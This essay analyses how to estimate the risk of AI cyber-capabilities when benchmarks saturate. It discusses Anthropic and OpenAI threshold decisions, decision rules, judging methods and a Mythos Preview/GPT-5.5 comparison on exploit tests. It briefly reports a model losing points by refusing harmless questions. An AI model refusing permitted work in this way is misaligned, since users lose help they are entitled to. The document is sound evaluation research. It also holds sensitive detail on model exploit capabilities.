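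The agency knows enough about the faults around Japan to name a largest plausible earthquake, which gives it a severe but finite worst case. AI analysts have no comparable knowledge with which to set a limit on how capable the next model could be. A false tsunami alarm also takes only a few hours of people's time, whereas holding back a useful model for months can deprive them of a great deal.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI decided

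In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed whether AI had automated enough of AI research to double the pace of progress, a threshold in the company's safety policy, and concluded that it had not. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

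To support that answer, Anthropic needed an upper limit on its models' ability from outside the saturated tests. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes one source, CoBench, a set of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. It measures how often a model finds the root cause, and Anthropic left out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview solved reliably. Model 2, the company's strongest internal model, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. Because Model 2 still fails more than a third of these problems, the score gives some information about the upper end of its ability, although the 85% mark is a judgement.

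Anthropic had less evidence in February, when it published its first *Risk Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were already saturated. The company based its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treated uncertainty in two ways. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less conviction. Anthropic raised the rating for the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions from "very low" to "low", even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The precautionary increase seems the better approach for saturated tests. When a test no longer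 gives an upper bound on capability, the range of possible risk extends upward, and anyone who reads only an unchanged "low" will miss that.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. While the question was still open, OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

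OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Since Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a new set of 20 recent ones. It also had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and Astra broke into both. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

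OpenAI thus asked for evidence that the model was below the threshold, while Anthropic kept its rating until it had evidence that its models were above one. OpenAI's default fits a saturated test better, because a perfect score can't show that a model is below a threshold. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, though, because experts can check within weeks whether a model can exploit a browser, but it is much harder to measure how fast research would have gone without AI.

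OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September even though the model had crossed the threshold. The release came with stronger protections and more limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and the decision depended on those protections. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the company's previous model, and other safeguards apply when it fails to refuse. Such measures can lower the harm curve. SaferAI's experts assumed that criminals had full access to the model, so their estimate is no longer a lower limit for a model with effective safeguards. It would apply again if someone stole the model or found a reliable way around the safeguards.

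Any rule of this kind also needs a fixed threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. There may be good reasons for the change, but a developer that can raise T after seeing L can always avoid concluding that a risk is too high.

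Some developers replace saturated tests with evaluations that rely on people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that Anthropic's later decision on chemical and biological risks from Claude Mythos 5.1 depended on "human-intensive evaluations". These have no fixed maximum score, but they are slow, and each one applies to only one model.

### If every saturated test were a stop signal

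A critic could say that this approach makes progress impossible, because a developer that had to assume the worst about everything a saturated benchmark can't measure could hardly release anything. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation on 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Developers might also avoid easy tests or stop publishing results. The rule protects nobody if developers abandon it when it becomes inconvenient, and thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the result.

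Someone who has only a range for the probability doesn't have to act on the worst case, though the objection is right about anyone who always does. Manski recommends minimax regret, a rule that picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have. The rule therefore counts both the harm from releasing a dangerous model and the benefits lost by holding back a safe one.

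Suppose a full release is worth $10 million and a successful attack would cost $100 million. A restricted release is worth $6 million and reduces the expected damage by 70%. The model has a perfect score, and its probability of harm is at least 5%.

| | Net value at 5% | Net value at 25% | Net value at 100% | Largest regret if harm is 5–25% | Largest regret if harm is 5–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
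| Full release | $5m | −$15m | −$90m | $15m | $90m |
| Restricted release | $4.5m | −$1.5m | −$24m | $1.5m | $24m |
| No release | $0 | $0 | $0 | $5m | $5m |

If the developer can defend an upper limit of 25% on the probability of harm, minimax regret favours the restricted release. A rule based only on the worst outcome would still forbid any release, because holding the model back never loses money. If the developer has no upper limit below 100%, minimax regret also favours holding the model back.

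The critic has a point in the most serious cases. If the possible damage has no upper limit, the regret from releasing the model has no limit either, and the rule always recommends waiting. Someone then has to argue for a cap on the damage, such as the value of the systems an attacker could reach, and others can dispute it. For many saturated tests a cap is easy to find, because the outputs can hardly get more harmful, as with phishing emails that are already about as convincing as they can be.

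Waiting is also easier to accept if it has an end. Japan's forecasters use the word "Huge" for about 15 minutes because they know which measurement will replace it. OpenAI took about three and a half weeks to go from "cannot rule out" to a verdict on Astra. If a developer holds a model back without naming the test that would change its mind, the wait has no clear end, and the developer will probably give in to pressure and release the model before it has the evidence.

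## Evidence that tells apart models with the same maximum score

A developer that holds back a model because of a perfect score needs other evidence to distinguish it from other models with the same score. Testers can study how the models solved the original tasks or give them harder tasks. Either way, the analyst has to assume something about how the new evidence relates to the capability that the original tasks measured.

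### Judging pairs of correct solutions

A benchmark score records only whether each answer was right. Testers usually also keep a transcript of the model's reasoning, the commands it ran and the output it got back. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* asks whether transcripts of solved tasks can predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't seen.

The researchers simulated saturation using past results. They compared 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, with reference models from the half-year before each group. A task counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The researchers kept the harder tasks hidden and used them, with an item response model, to measure each target's real capability. They did this in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity tasks were 39 of the 40 in Cybench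 and 78 from InterCode.

The best method used a language model as a judge. The judge read a task and two correct transcripts, one from each of two models, and had to pick the one from the more capable model. It saw every pair in both orders, since judges can favour whichever transcript comes first. If the judge prefers a new model to a reference model in w of n comparisons, the smoothed log-odds are

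ℓ = log[(w + 1) / (n − w + 1)].

To convert ℓ into a difference in capability, the researchers also had the judge compare reference models with each other. Their capabilities were known, so these comparisons gave the change in ℓ per unit of capability, k. The new model's estimated capability is then

θ(new) = θ(reference) + ℓ / k.

With 75 wins in 100 comparisons and k = 1, the new model is about 1.07 units above the reference. The researchers averaged such estimates over all references and benchmarks, gave more weight to benchmarks on which the judge was more precise, and pulled the result towards the references' average.

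The baseline, which assigns every new model the average capability of the references, had a mean squared error of 1.37. Pairwise judging reduced this by a factor of 5.3, to 0.26, so a typical error fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5. In cybersecurity, the mean squared error fell from 1.39 to 0.26. Three simpler methods, such as having the judge rate one transcript at a time from 1 to 10, had mean squared errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was reliably better than the baseline once the researchers allowed for uncertainty.

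These results come from a mild form of saturation, because weaker reference models and some targets could still fail the "saturated" tasks. When the researchers required more models to solve a task before it counted, the advantage shrank:

| Models that must solve a task | Error as a share of the baseline's, all fields | Same, cybersecurity only |
|---|---|---|
| The three strongest references | 0.19 | 0.19 |
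| The six strongest references | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Every reference and target model | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The stricter rule removes the tasks that weaker models fail, which are the tasks where it is easiest to tell a strong correct solution from a weak one. It also moves those tasks into the hidden set, which changes the capability being predicted and generally brings the targets closer to the references. This makes the baseline's errors smaller, so there is less room to improve on it.

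The bottom row is the closest match to Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which both solved every Cybench task they were given. An error 60% below the baseline's would still be useful for models like these. In science, the judge did slightly worse than the baseline under the strictest rule, perhaps because short answers leave little to compare. Hacking transcripts are long, and removing either the commands or the reasoning from them roughly quadrupled the error. Developers often hide their models' reasoning, but on coding tasks the judge still beat the baseline for all six closed models tested without it.

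The method assumes that capable models solve tasks the same way capable models did six months earlier. This assumption failed in early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the study appeared. In mathematics, the judge put them 2.1 to 3.0 units below their real capability, and hiding the reasoning text only cut the squared error by about half. This is a serious problem for risk estimates, because an old harm estimate is most likely to be too low when capability jumps suddenly.

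The judge can also reward the wrong thing. In one physics example, it preferred a model that wrote out a full proof to one that relied on a known result, but it didn't detect a false statement in the proof. More comparisons don't remove this kind of bias, and in some fields they made the predictions worse. But the method costs only about $55 to $105 for half a year's models, so a developer could easily run it on transcripts it already has.

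### Requiring success every time

Testers can also learn more from old tasks by requiring a model to solve them repeatedly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers gave each question six times to each of 18 models.

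If a model answers a question correctly in c of six tries, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model with five correct tries out of six scores 83% by the usual measure but only 5/15, or 33%, by this one. Multiplying the result across the four variants gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

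The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be correct. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Some of that gap is unrelated to ability, since Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points by refusing harmless questions. "Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for the stricter measure, because Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the average shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries.

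This method works best for models that score just below the maximum. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a corrected Cybench score of 96%. If its failures were spread evenly over the tasks, it would solve a typical task four times in a row only 85% of the time. If it always failed the same one or two tasks, the figure would stay near 96%. That difference matters when an attacker's first failed attempt sets off an alarm. But Mythos Preview solved every task in all ten trials, so its consistency score is at the maximum too. Consistency also can't replace a harder test, because a model that never fails easy tasks may still be unable to do harder ones.

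### Success as a function of the token budget

A tester who varies the token budget gets a curve of success against budget instead of a single score. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) recommends reporting the whole curve, which shows whether success was still rising at the largest budget tested. About 8% of AISI's self-contained hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

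McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give the details. They had results for ten models on 71 hacking tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and used the newer of two versions of Mythos Preview. All ten models were still improving at the limit, by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers split the progress between model generations into three parts:

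- Reach: the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts.
- Reliability: how often it solves the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency: how many tokens it needs to solve them.

Models that saturate a benchmark have maximum reach and reliability on it, but they can still differ in efficiency. If one model solves every task with a million tokens each and another needs ten million, a token limit between those amounts will separate their scores. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) similarly compares models on Cybench at fixed levels of cost.

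Using efficiency to estimate capability above a benchmark's ceiling assumes that models that solve easy tasks efficiently can also solve harder ones. McFadyen and colleagues found some support for this in hacking, where newer models solved harder tasks and also needed fewer tokens. But on two sets of very hard academic questions, newer models solved more without becoming clearly more efficient. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so efficiency is better evidence about a whole benchmark than about a few tasks.

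Larger token budgets can also widen the gap between models. AISI estimates that going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. Results at high budgets therefore matter more for estimating harm, even if a low budget is better for ranking models.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Comparing Anthropic's Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is close to a natural experiment. The two models came out at about the same time and did similarly well on several cyber benchmarks, and researchers then tested both on harder ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated its model's cyber capabilities, because GPT-5.5 matched it on many tests.

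Part of the confusion arose because "Mythos Preview" referred to two versions, an early one and a stronger one that Anthropic gave to partner companies in April. The early version was close to GPT-5.5. The April version was better, but many of the benchmarks used for the comparison didn't show this because scores were already near the maximum. On AISI's longest self-contained hacking tasks, for instance, both models succeeded almost every time.

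| Test | Mythos Preview | Version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, full attacks completed | 3 of 10 | Early | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, full attacks completed | 6 of 10 | April | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, full attacks completed | 3 of 10 | April | 0 of 10 |
| ExploitGym, vulnerabilities exploited | 157 of 898 | Probably April | 120 of 898 |
| ExploitBench, full control of the program | 18 of 41 | April | 0 of 41, or 1 with OpenAI's own tool |
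| Epoch AI's cyber index, months ahead of trend | 7 (3 to 13) | April | 3 (1 to 5) |

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and Cooling Tower is an attack on an industrial control system. With ten attempts per model, the number of completed attacks is weak evidence of a difference between models, because two equally good models could differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

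The ranges also record how far each attempt got, which uses more of the data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Both models could still improve on this measure, although both have perfect corrected scores on Cybench.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models 898 real vulnerabilities and two hours to turn each into a working attack. Mythos Preview exploited 157, GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and Opus 4.6 exploited only 15. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 therefore differ tenfold here, although their Cybench scores don't distinguish them. Wang and colleagues told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow such an attack, so Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of those it could have, and the benchmark is still far from saturated.

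The gap was widest on ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley (2026) built from 41 bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It gives credit for 16 separate achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary commands. Public models often caused crashes but rarely got further. Mythos Preview's lead was only 38 to 27 on the V8 tasks in ExploitGym. A likely reason is that ExploitGym's main results are for software with standard defences switched off, while ExploitBench leaves them on. If so, the two models differ most on the hardest targets.

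Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence intervals in the table overlap, so the four-month difference between the models is uncertain. The index is still a better summary than any single test because it includes newer benchmarks, which can show differences between models when older ones are saturated.

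Mythos Preview's lead also depends on cost. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes tests in which the security company XBOW found Mythos Preview unusually precise for the number of tokens it used. But XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Attackers with a fixed budget might gain less from the stronger model than the table suggests.

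### What a harder test does to the harm estimate

The analyst adds a result like this to a harm estimate by multiplying in another likelihood. The two analysts from earlier have priors centred on a capability of 3 logits, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Suppose that a new model has solved all 40 tasks of difficulty 0 and that, as before, the probability of harm is 5% for a capability below 6 and 30% above it.

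The testers now give the model 20 harder tasks, all of difficulty 6, and it solves m of them. If p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − 6))) is its chance of solving one, then

posterior ∝ prior × P(40 of 40 | θ) × pᵐ(1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵐ.

For 15 successes, the new factor is highest at θ = 7.1 and falls on both sides. The five failures therefore provide an upper limit on θ, which the likelihood of a perfect score does not.

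| Evidence | Chance θ is above 6, narrow prior | Same, wide prior | Probability of harm, narrow prior | Same, wide prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score only | 0.6% | 43% | 5% | 16% |
| Also solves 15 of 20 harder tasks | 81% | 99% | 25% | 30% |
| Also solves 5 of 20 harder tasks | under 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Also solves 15 of 20 tasks that test a related skill | 2% | 57% | 5% | 19% |

With only the perfect score to go on, one analyst's estimate of the probability of harm was three times the other's. After the model attempts 20 harder tasks, the estimates are 25% and 30% if it succeeds on 15, and practically the same if it succeeds on 5. Repeating the old tasks any number of times could not have brought the estimates this close together.

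The bottom row shows the results if the two tests don't measure the same capability, and a model's ability on the new tasks differs from the capability that matters for harm by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 logits. The same 15 successes then raise the second analyst's estimate only from 16% to 19%, and hardly change the first analyst's. The value of a harder test therefore depends heavily on how closely the skill it measures matches the one in the harm curve, which analysts rarely know. They could estimate this from models that have taken both tests and scored below the maximum on each.

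### When the new test measures something else

The cyber tests require different skills. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), which runs one hacking agent on several benchmarks, describes Cybench as a test of broad problem-solving and ExploitGym as a test of long, low-level work on a single exploit. The ranking of models changes even within ExploitGym. Mythos Preview was ahead on ordinary programs and on V8, but GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws in the Linux kernel to Mythos Preview's 12. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a single measure of hacking ability can't rank models correctly for every kind of target.

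An attacker has to find a vulnerability before exploiting it. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits but is less sure that it was one in finding vulnerabilities. Companies that used the model reported many more vulnerabilities than usual, but they also spent far more on looking for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. An analyst who used ExploitBench to raise the estimates for both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities would be going beyond the evidence.

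The ranges cover whole attacks, so they are the closest of these tests to real harm. However, AISI says that its networks have no active defenders and that triggering an alert carries no penalty. A model that completes The Last Ones can attack a small, badly defended company once it is inside the network. It is not yet known whether the model could do the same to a well-defended company. AISI plans to add defenders to its ranges.

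Models can quickly reach the maximum score on new tests too. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes the Stanford AI Index's warning that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." When ExploitBench came out in May 2026, the best model scored 18 of 41, and by September OpenAI was reporting 100% for Astra. A harder test turns "at least c" into a range for today's models, but it may only give a higher minimum for the next ones.

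The harm estimates are harder to extend. SaferAI's experts estimated how dangerous a model would be if it could solve a given Cybench or BountyBench task, but not if it could exploit 18 of 41 browser bugs. The worked example assumed a 30% probability of harm above a capability of 6. An ExploitBench result can place a model further along the harm curve, but the experts' estimates stop at the old ceiling. Only new expert estimates or data on real attacks can extend the curve past that point.

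The double counting described earlier is a risk here too. If some experts assumed that any model able to solve the hardest Cybench task could also write browser exploits, their estimate already suits Mythos Preview fairly well. It would then be better to lower the estimate for Opus 4.6, which almost never managed to write such an exploit, rather than raise the one for Mythos Preview.

The new evidence should also change only the risk factors it bears on. In the ransomware scenario, skill at writing exploits could affect how often a group gets into a company and how many attacks it can attempt in a year, but it has little to do with how much a victim can afford to pay. An analyst who raised every factor because of one browser test would make the same kind of correlated error that the saturated score caused, but in the opposite direction.
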